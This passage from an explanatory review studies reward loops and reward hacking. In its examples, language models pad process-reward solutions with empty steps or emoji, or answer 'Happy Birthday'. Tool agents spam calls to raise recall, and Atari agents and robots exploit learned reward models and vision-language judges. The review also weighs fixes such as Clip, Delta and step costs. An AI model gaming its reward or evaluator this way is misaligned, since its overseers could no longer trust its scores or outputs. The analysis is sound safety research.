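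The training labels for that reward model came from a larger model, which continued each partial solution eight times. A step counted as correct if at least one of the eight continuations reached the right answer. A sentence that adds nothing therefore counts as correct as long as the larger model can still complete the solution after it.

In one example, the trained model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It began with short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later it wrote "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The total return was 146.42. The low scores suggest that the reward model could distinguish these steps from better ones, but each step still increased the return. At 0.13 each, 39 empty steps add more reward than a correct answer. As the solutions got longer, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji,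 which presumably let the model fit more of them in.

The table gives the accuracy on MATH when the model always chose the most probable next word.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Correct answer and a learned outcome reward | 30.57 |
| Correct answer and step rewards, after one pass through the data | 11.16 |

The learned outcome reward neither helped nor hurt. The model received it once per solution, so it couldn't collect more by writing more.

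The summed reward explains the long solutions better than the wrong ones, since a padded solution can still reach the correct answer. One likely reason accuracy fell is that a correct answer added only 5 points to a return of over 140, so differences in the number of steps would have dominated what the model learned. Solutions that hit the length limit before reaching an answer would also have lowered accuracy.

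Gao and colleagues also tested the reward directly by padding a correct solution. They added nonsense steps to the end of one copy and repeated a middle step in another. Both copies received far higher total step rewards than the original. Knox and colleagues recommend this sort of comparison between sample trajectories. It shows that the reward itself favoured padding, whatever else happened in training.

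### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step rewards. *Clip* uses a threshold η and replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0).

A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and one below it loses the difference. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets 0, and the step before it keeps its full score:

rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, then rₖ for k = K − 1, then 0 for k = K.

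These differences add up to r₁, however many steps the solution has.

Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.8. The last column shows the total if the model adds two empty steps that score 0.2 each.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Total with two empty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scores | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Clip | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
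| Delta | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, the reverse of the order in potential-based shaping. PPO credits a step with the rewards from that step onwards, and from step k onwards Delta's differences add up to rₖ, the score of step k. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. For the process rewards, this is the same as setting γ to 0, the value at which Knox and Stone's robots reached the goal even though their trainers' rewards contained loops.

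Delta alone still gives the model a small incentive to delay the ending. An empty step that scores 0.2 gets a credit of 0.2, while the last step gets none. Applying Clip first turns the 0.2 into −0.6, which removes that incentive.

Both changes prevented the collapse. Accuracy after five passes through the data was 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both, hardly better than the 30.58% from rewarding only correct answers. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the repaired step rewards changed this measure of accuracy on MATH by less than one point, and slightly lowered it for one model. The gains were somewhat larger, up to 1.8 points, when the models picked words at random according to their probabilities. The experiments are good evidence that Clip and Delta stop the padding from ruining the model, but much weaker evidence that the repaired step rewards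 are worth adding.

### Counting only the worst step

People who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions typically score each solution by its worst step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that training should use the same measure. In their method, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0.

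If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the first two each get a return of 0.6 and the third gets 0. If the model adds an empty step that scores 0.2, all four steps get 0.2. If the empty step scores 0.95 instead, the returns don't change. A longer solution therefore can't earn more than a shorter one just by having more steps.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the minimum. They multiply each score rᵢ by a weight,

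exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and add up the results as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value they chose, the three-step solution gets 0.64 instead of exactly 0.6.

Their reward model could also give negative scores, so the language model could exploit the sum by avoiding steps that might lose points, as well as by padding. In one training example, three planning steps scored well, while some of the six calculation steps contained errors and lost points. Training on the sum made the planning steps more likely and the faulty calculations less likely. The language model could avoid the losses by only planning. One response to a trigonometry problem consists of seven steps about which identities to use and never works out a number.

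Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the step rewards collapsed by training step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. This happened even when a tenth of the problems also had a reward for the correct answer.

| Training with the minimum or with answers only | Average of five benchmarks (%) | Average without AMC23 (%) |
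|---|---|---|
| Process rewards only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Process rewards, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

Most of the mixed reward's lead comes from a single benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60.0%. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version from each run, which makes unstable methods look better than they are. The speed advantage seems better supported, since training with process rewards reached the same accuracy on another benchmark in about 30% of the steps.

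Even with the minimum, the model eventually found another way to exploit the reward in every run that used only process rewards. In the run shown in the paper, this happened at step 270, when the model began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to leave the response empty, and the reward model scored these responses highly.

Cheng and colleagues attribute these short replies to the reward model, which scores the last step without any information that the reply ends there. But taking the minimum of the step scores also favours short replies, because each further step can lower the result and none can raise it. Summing the scores had encouraged the model to write too many steps.

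Another version of the problem came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts to decide whether a response was better than expected. When the researchers calculated it per step, responses with more steps had more subtracted. The model then stopped putting blank lines between steps, so the program counted an entire solution as one step.

The paper also describes a collapse that did involve repetition. In a run with doubled process rewards, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass as correct at step 361, and accuracy had collapsed by step 365. Giving these responses a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words. Neither the minimum nor the reward for a correct answer grows with each repetition, so the repetition probably spread because it accompanied answers that earned a reward.

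### Rewarding changes in progress

Chen and colleagues reward their image-reading agents for changes in total progress instead of adding up scores. They prove that this is the only kind of progress reward that is loop-neutral, meaning it sums to zero over every closed cycle.

Their theorem covers rewards that depend only on progress before and after a step. Let F(a, b) be the reward when progress goes from a to b, and let h(x) stand for F(0, x). Suppose the rewards sum to zero, without discounting, over every cycle. Three cycles are then enough:

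- Staying at 0 earns F(0, 0), so F(0, 0) = 0.
- Going from 0 to x and back earns h(x) + F(x, 0), so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
- Going from 0 to a, then to b and back to 0 earns h(a) + F(a, b) − h(b), so F(a, b) = h(b) − h(a).

The reward must therefore be a difference between two values of the same function. Conversely, such differences always cancel over a cycle. This result is close to the 1999 shaping theorem without discounting, but it concerns cycles of progress rather than which policy is best.

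A designer might instead reward the agent at every step for its current level of progress. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, and a limit of 20 steps. The agent can complete one subgoal per step, and answering ends the task. If it answers on step 10, it collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1, or 5.5. If it completes nine subgoals and then waits until time runs out, it collects 14.4. If the designer rewards only the change in progress at each step, the agent earns 1 for answering and 0.9 for waiting.

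Chen and colleagues compared the two rewards by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text. Their strict measure requires the agent to complete every subgoal with valid evidence.

| Reward for progress | 500 test episodes (%) | 200 held-out episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8 | 15.5 |
| Current level at every step | 22.6 | 12.0 |
| None | 23.8 | 12.5 |

The difference between the first two rewards on the larger test was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.6. Rewarding the current level did no better than giving no reward for progress.

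Chen and colleagues say their theory predicts this gap, because the agent earns the cumulative reward again for subgoals it has already completed. However, they didn't measure how often the agent repeated itself or waited under each reward, so the lower completion rate might have another cause.

The training method could make the agent worse without teaching it to stall. It weights each action by that action's immediate reward, not by the sum of all later rewards, so the agent doesn't learn to wait in order to collect a larger total. But the cumulative reward reinforces useless actions as well as useful ones. If progress stands at 0.5, even a useless action earns 0.5, and training makes that action more likely. The experiment supports rewarding changes in progress, but it doesn't show that agents trained on the cumulative reward went round in circles.

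### Agents that keep calling tools

The clearest recent cases of runaway repetition come from agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a chemistry program. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports a test in which the reward was *recall*, the share of the required calls the agent made with the right name and arguments. The reward did not penalize extra calls. After 100 training steps, an agent based on Qwen-2.5-7B made 18.33 calls per question, although the questions needed 3.15 on average. About half of the calls were to a tool the agent had already used. In 97% of episodes, the agent reached its limit on calls without giving an answer.

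Like the boat, this agent failed to finish its task, but its reward had an upper limit. Recall can't exceed 1, so an agent that has made all the required calls gains nothing from another one. Until then, each extra call is a guess that might match a required call, with no penalty if it doesn't. Calling a tool again with different arguments can therefore make sense, but repeating an identical call earns nothing new. The reward is a better explanation for the agent's failure to limit its calls than for any exact repeats.

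*ASTRA* (2026) found much the same with recall measured over subtasks. The number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. When the researchers rewarded only *precision*, which here is the number of solved subtasks divided by the number of calls, the agents made very few calls. Training was stable with the F1 score,

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that solves four subtasks with four calls gets an F1 of 1. If it makes 16 calls to solve the same four, its recall is still 1, but its F1 falls to 0.4. In *One Policy Is Enough*, adding precision to the reward brought the number of calls to within 0.1 of the number needed. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) identifies the same problem with recall, which is that more calls give the agent more chances of a match.

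Some training setups come closer to rewarding repetition itself. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a language model judges whether an agent shows good working habits, such as fixing a program and testing it again. The paper warns that an agent can mislead the judge by rerunning the same test several times. To counter this, it penalizes repeated and pointless calls but gives no reward for avoiding them, so the agent can't earn reward from this check.

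*SEARL* (2026) rewards an agent at each step for a tool call that runs successfully and returns valid output. Under that rule alone, the agent could collect the reward again by repeating the same successful call. Whether such a loop is worthwhile depends on the size of this reward, the limit on calls and the reward for a correct answer.

Heavy tool use can also develop without a reward for each call. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe "tool-call hacking", in which search agents rely on a narrow set of tools or make calls whose results don't affect their reasoning. They say the usual reward depends on the response's format and the final answer, so another call doesn't automatically increase it. Their alternative rewards individual steps for citing evidence correctly but averages these rewards, so an agent can't raise the average just by adding steps of the same quality.

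### Repetition that earns nothing

*WebCoder* (2026) tracked how often an agent that builds websites repeated a tool call with no change in between. During a bad stretch of training, the rate rose from 0.24% to 2.45% while the reward fell. When the reward recovered, the rate dropped to 0.86%. In a reward loop, the reward would have risen with the repetition.

Other work from 2026 traces repetition to poor understanding of the task. Dupty and Guo (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, describe agents that misjudge the environment's current state and so confidently repeat actions it doesn't allow. *HIPIF* (2026) describes agents that keep taking the same action and getting the same observation while working on one subgoal. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar unproductive loops in models that differ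 in size and training. These loops are closer to the rewardless cycles described earlier, and the first two papers penalise the repetition because it makes no progress.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model repeats a failed search without having been trained on the task. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B had stored the words it read in three images, then had to find the image that contained "think". It searched for a record labelled "think", but its labels described regions of the images, so the search returned nothing. It made 11 such searches in a row. This model hadn't been trained with their progress reward, so the reward can't have caused the repetition.

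A deployed model that repeats itself is not necessarily in a reward loop, because it normally receives no reward while people use it. It may still have a habit from training, as Gao and colleagues' model did when it performed badly on test problems that earned it no reward. But the same output could also come from a misunderstanding, as in the search for "think".

Testing whether the reward caused the repetition requires access to the training reward. Researchers can remove the repeated steps from a typical training solution and score it again. If the return falls, the reward favoured repetition. If the return stays the same or rises, something else caused the repetition. How often the model repeated itself before training also matters, because a reward can favour a habit the model already had.

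## What removes a reward loop, and at what cost?

In the toy world with γ = 0.99 and a finish bonus of 5, circling is worth 9.46 and finishing is worth 4.09. A designer can make finishing worth more by more than doubling the bonus, or by subtracting 0.07 from the reward at every step. The penalty looks like a much smaller change, but if the agent has a quick way to fail, too large a penalty makes it fail early to avoid further penalties.

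### Raising the bonus

Finishing gives the agent a higher return than looping only if the bonus exceeds about 11.6, the break-even value from the earlier table. Cutting the item's reward from 1 to below 0.43 also makes finishing the better option.

When γ is close to 1, the break-even bonus is roughly 0.1/(1 − γ) + 1.5, where 0.1 is the ring's average reward per step. To set the bonus, the designer needs to know how much reward the best loop yields, and has to recheck the bonus whenever γ changes.

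The training program can also cancel the increase by clipping rewards, as is common in Atari research. A bonus of 12 would then count as 1, the same as the item, and the agent would keep circling.

A larger reward at the goal doesn't help if the reward inside the loop grows with it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent starts in a common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. After leaving, it enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

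Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the agent M/20 for each step it spends in the intermediate state. If ε is 0.01, a full trip to the goal and back takes 102 steps on average and earns 1.05M, or about M/97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns more however large M is, so the agent stays there. By the designer's real standard it averages −1, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues use average reward, so their example has no γ to lower.

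### Charging for every step

Let c be the cost of each step. At γ = 0.99, an agent that circles forever pays a discounted total of 99c, while one that takes the corridor pays about 18c. It finishes if

4.09 − 18c > 9.46 − 99c,

which means c must be above about 0.066. At a cost of 0.07, a lap still nets 0.3, so the ring is still a reward loop. It just isn't worth staying in, because finishing now also ends the charges. The cost needed rises to 0.097 at γ = 0.999 and approaches 0.1 as γ approaches 1, whereas the bonus needed grows without limit.

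The danger is that ending the run any other way also stops the penalties. Suppose falling into a pit one step from the start ends the run without a bonus.

| Cost per step | Circle for ever | Finish | Jump into the pit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.46 | 4.09 | 0 | circle |
| 0.05 | 4.51 | 3.19 | −0.05 | circle |
| 0.10 | −0.44 | 2.29 | −0.10 | finish |
| 0.30 | −20.24 | −1.32 | −0.30 | jump |

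The agent finishes only if the cost is between about 0.066 and 0.24. A penalty of 5 for falling into the pit would raise the upper limit to about 0.53.

If the corridor were 50 steps long and the pit had no penalty, no value of the cost would work. The agent would circle if the cost were below about 0.097 and jump into the pit if it were higher. The designer would also have to change something else, such as the bonus or the pit penalty.

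A recent robot experiment with a step penalty is more informative about how the program recognised success than about the penalty itself. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images. In one version, the robot received a penalty for each step and a reward for predicted progress, and the episode ended once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeded 0.6.

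Success rose by 5.7 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 11.1. In a related set of runs, Robometer's success test classified 89% of these wrong-drawer failures as successes, but only 73% of the real successes. Opening the wrong drawer was therefore often a way to stop the step penalty. However, training on Robometer's success score without a step penalty also raised wrong-drawer failures, by 10.9 points, so Robometer's misclassification explains the increase better than the penalty does.

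### Paying for each item once

If the item in the ring gives a reward only once, the agent does one lap to collect it and then finishes, for a return of 4.60. Further laps earn nothing, so the agent eventually finishes if the bonus is positive. It would skip the lap only if the bonus were above 11.6, the same threshold as for endless laps.

The state has to include whether the agent has already collected the item. Without that record, the agent's best option is to choose between the exits at random, which earns at most about 4.21. Keeping such records for many items can take a lot of memory or computation.

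The designer also has to decide what counts as the same item. Peter Whidden's Pokémon agent could collect a reward only once for each screen, but animated flowers kept changing the picture, so the same place counted as new screens. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a language model that learned to judge answers by writing critiques. The model received a process reward when its critiques resembled human ones.

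Late in a long training run, the model began to produce identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. To stop this, the researchers instructed the program that compared the critiques to check first for repeated arguments. This is close to rewarding each argument only once, and it works only if the program recognises repeated arguments when they are reworded. Cheng and colleagues' model avoided a penalty for repetition by rewording what it repeated.

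### Lowering the discount factor

With a bonus of 5, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 makes the agent finish without any change to the rewards, but this works only if γ is between about 0.879 and 0.968.

This range of discount factors shrinks quickly as the corridor gets longer. With 24 steps instead of 20, no discount factor makes the agent finish for a bonus of 5. With 30 steps, the bonus has to be at least 6.75 even at the most favourable γ. Lowering γ is therefore a poor fix for long tasks unless the agent receives other rewards on the way, as Knox and Stone's robots did when their trainers praised correct steps.

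A designer who wants to keep γ at 0.99 can instead let the learner count rewards from the next run, as in Knox and Stone's continuing tasks. This lowers the break-even bonus to about 2.1. Potential-based shaping also works at a high γ, but it only makes added rewards harmless and can't remove a loop from the original reward function.

### Setting a time limit

A limit of 100 steps caps the gain from looping, but an agent whose input includes the time left still does eight laps before finishing the task. At γ = 0.99, this plan earns 7.06, compared with 6.00 for circling until time runs out.

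This agent would go straight to the finish only if the limit were 20 to 29 steps, which leaves no time for a lap first. With a lower limit, it can't reach the finish at all. A designer who doesn't know the length of the shortest route could easily choose the wrong limit.

Hiding the clock from the agent sometimes helps. An agent that can't see the clock and never chooses at random must either circle for the whole episode or finish at once. It needs six laps to earn more than the finishing bonus, so under any limit from 20 to 59 steps it finishes at once, whereas an agent with a clock would do up to three laps first. If the limit is 60 steps or more, the agent without a clock never finishes.

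Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the agent the remaining time whenever the limit is part of the task. They compared PPO agents with and without this information on 19 standard simulated control tasks, and the agents that had it performed better and more consistently on several of them. The benefit was clearest at γ = 1, where agents without the information often did very badly. One simulated hopping robot learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive, which is a one-state reward loop.

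Giving an agent the remaining time as an input can also prevent wasted moves. In a small grid, each move gave a reward of -1 and standing still gave 0. An agent had three steps to reach one of two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. When both goals were too far away to reach in time, the agent that received the remaining time stood still, while the agent that didn't receive it set out anyway.

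These experiments are good evidence that a visible clock improves learning under a time limit, but they don't test whether it fixes reward loops. An agent that can see the time may also take more risks as the limit approaches. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a driver can wait in a queue of cars or overtake, which is faster but has a 10% chance of a crash. An agent that has used up its spare time on rewarding laps would have more reason to overtake.

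### What happened to OpenAI's proposals?

In its 2016 post, OpenAI suggested demonstrations, human feedback and transfer from similar games as ways to avoid misspecified rewards. Researchers have since worked on all three, though apparently not with CoastRunners.

The argument for demonstrations was that nearly all people try to finish the race, so an agent that imitates them will too. But an imitator can't become much better than the people it imitates. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the expert lost at Pong by an average of 8 points, while agents that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons of their behaviour won by about 19.

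Demonstrations helped most where agents had trouble finding anything worth rewarding. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress when trained on comparisons alone. In Enduro, where the expert played poorly, demonstrations made the agents worse.

For human feedback, OpenAI thought that a very small amount might have kept the boat from circling. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a practical way to use it. A person watches two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, with the probability of preferring the first clip given by

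exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. If the first total is higher by 1, the predicted probability is about 73%. The agent then trains on the predicted rewards.

When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It could then repeat the same volley endlessly. Continuing to collect comparisons during training gave better results, because people could judge the behaviour the agent had actually learned. (The comparisons in this test came from a program that used the game score, but the point about timing is the same.)

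Clips this short make reward loops hard to spot, because a person who sees two seconds of the boat hitting a target can't tell whether it is on its first lap or its fiftieth.

### Did agents exploit learned rewards by repeating themselves?

Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In the Atari games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real game score collapsed.

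Marklund and colleagues describe the behaviour in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent stayed on the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of catching him.

Their explanation is that people prefer a clip partly because of what they expect to happen next. Reaching the top rung is good because the key is nearby, but the reward model treats the rung itself as rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves in this way, the standard method learns the expected future return, up to a constant, instead of the reward. The intermediate state then gets a reward that grows with the reward at the goal, so a larger goal reward doesn't remove the loop.

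This probably explains much of the behaviour on the ladder. But Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from their agents, so training was effectively one continuous episode. That doesn't fit Marklund and colleagues' claim that completing the level prevents any further reward by ending the game. The rung was more likely attractive because the agent could collect its reward on every step, while the key took much longer to reach again. Most of the comparisons also came from a program that used the game score, not from people anticipating the future.

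In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, hiding the ends of games from the agent kept it from learning to resurface. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, which the agent could more than make up for by staying underwater and shooting more enemies.

Their experiments with human annotators produced repetition more directly. The annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", the paper's term for situations where agents got stuck repeating useless behaviour instead of exploring. In Pong and Breakout, annotators prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. This is another case of an agent undoing progress to earn the same reward again.

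Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they stopped updating the reward model. When feedback continued, annotators could mark down a loop once it appeared often enough in the clips. Even then, the agent's score fell temporarily in some runs while its predicted reward rose. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at the rate they give. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls it one of the biggest open questions whether better reward models can prevent such exploitation in practice.

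### Common-sense rewards in 2026

OpenAI's remaining proposal was to infer a "common sense" reward function from many similar games. Today's closest equivalent is a vision-language model, trained on large amounts of text and images, that can judge whether a robot seems to have completed its instructions. These models give high rewards where they shouldn't, as OpenAI had warned a transferred reward function might.

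In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used only a vision-language model's judgement to train a simulated robot to fit a nut. The predicted reward increased, but the robot never completed the task. On tasks like this, the model often reported success while the robot was still picking up the object.

Rewriting the model's instructions before training, based on a few demonstrations (usually 3 to 10), reduced these errors. Robots then learned better in simulation, and the method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The robots received their reward only once, at the end of an episode, so these false successes could not form a loop within an episode. A model that gave a reward on every step would keep rewarding the robot for holding the object in the misleading position.

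Such errors can increase even when the success rate rises. In Luo and colleagues' real-robot tests of their drawer policies, training on Robometer's score raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% but also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports more repeated phrases in language model output after training on scores from a model that judged text against a list of criteria. The repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58, compared with 7.52 under a method that used comparisons between responses and a planned order of training tasks. The paper suggests that judges overlook repetition, which would let models repeat themselves without losing reward. But the increase is small, and these scores alone don't establish that each repetition earned more reward.

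The table lists the repairs. Its figures are for the toy world with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 5, unless otherwise noted.

| Repair | Term changed | New failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bonus | Value of finishing; G must exceed 11.6 | Becomes too small as γ rises; clipping can cancel it | Arithmetic; proof by Marklund and colleagues that loop rewards can grow with the goal's |
| Cost per step | Value of both options; c must exceed 0.066 | Agent may prefer a quick failure | Arithmetic; Luo and colleagues test a cost only together with other rewards |
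| One-time payment | Reward for every lap after the first | Larger state; near-copies may still pay | Arithmetic; repeated critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* |
| Lower γ | Weight of later laps and of the finish; works from 0.879 to 0.968 | Distant finish loses its value | Arithmetic; Knox and Stone's experiments |
| Time limit | Number of laps available | Looping until the last moment, or no time to finish | Arithmetic; Pardo and colleagues on visible clocks, but not on loops |
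| Demonstrations | Imitation replaces the comparison of returns | Agent copies the expert's weaknesses | Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues |
| Continuing human feedback | Reward per lap, once people notice the loop | Hours of labelling; annotators can create new loops | Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues |
| Transferred reward | Rewards for both the loop and the finish | Reward for false successes | Robot experiments by Gumbsch and colleagues and Luo and colleagues |
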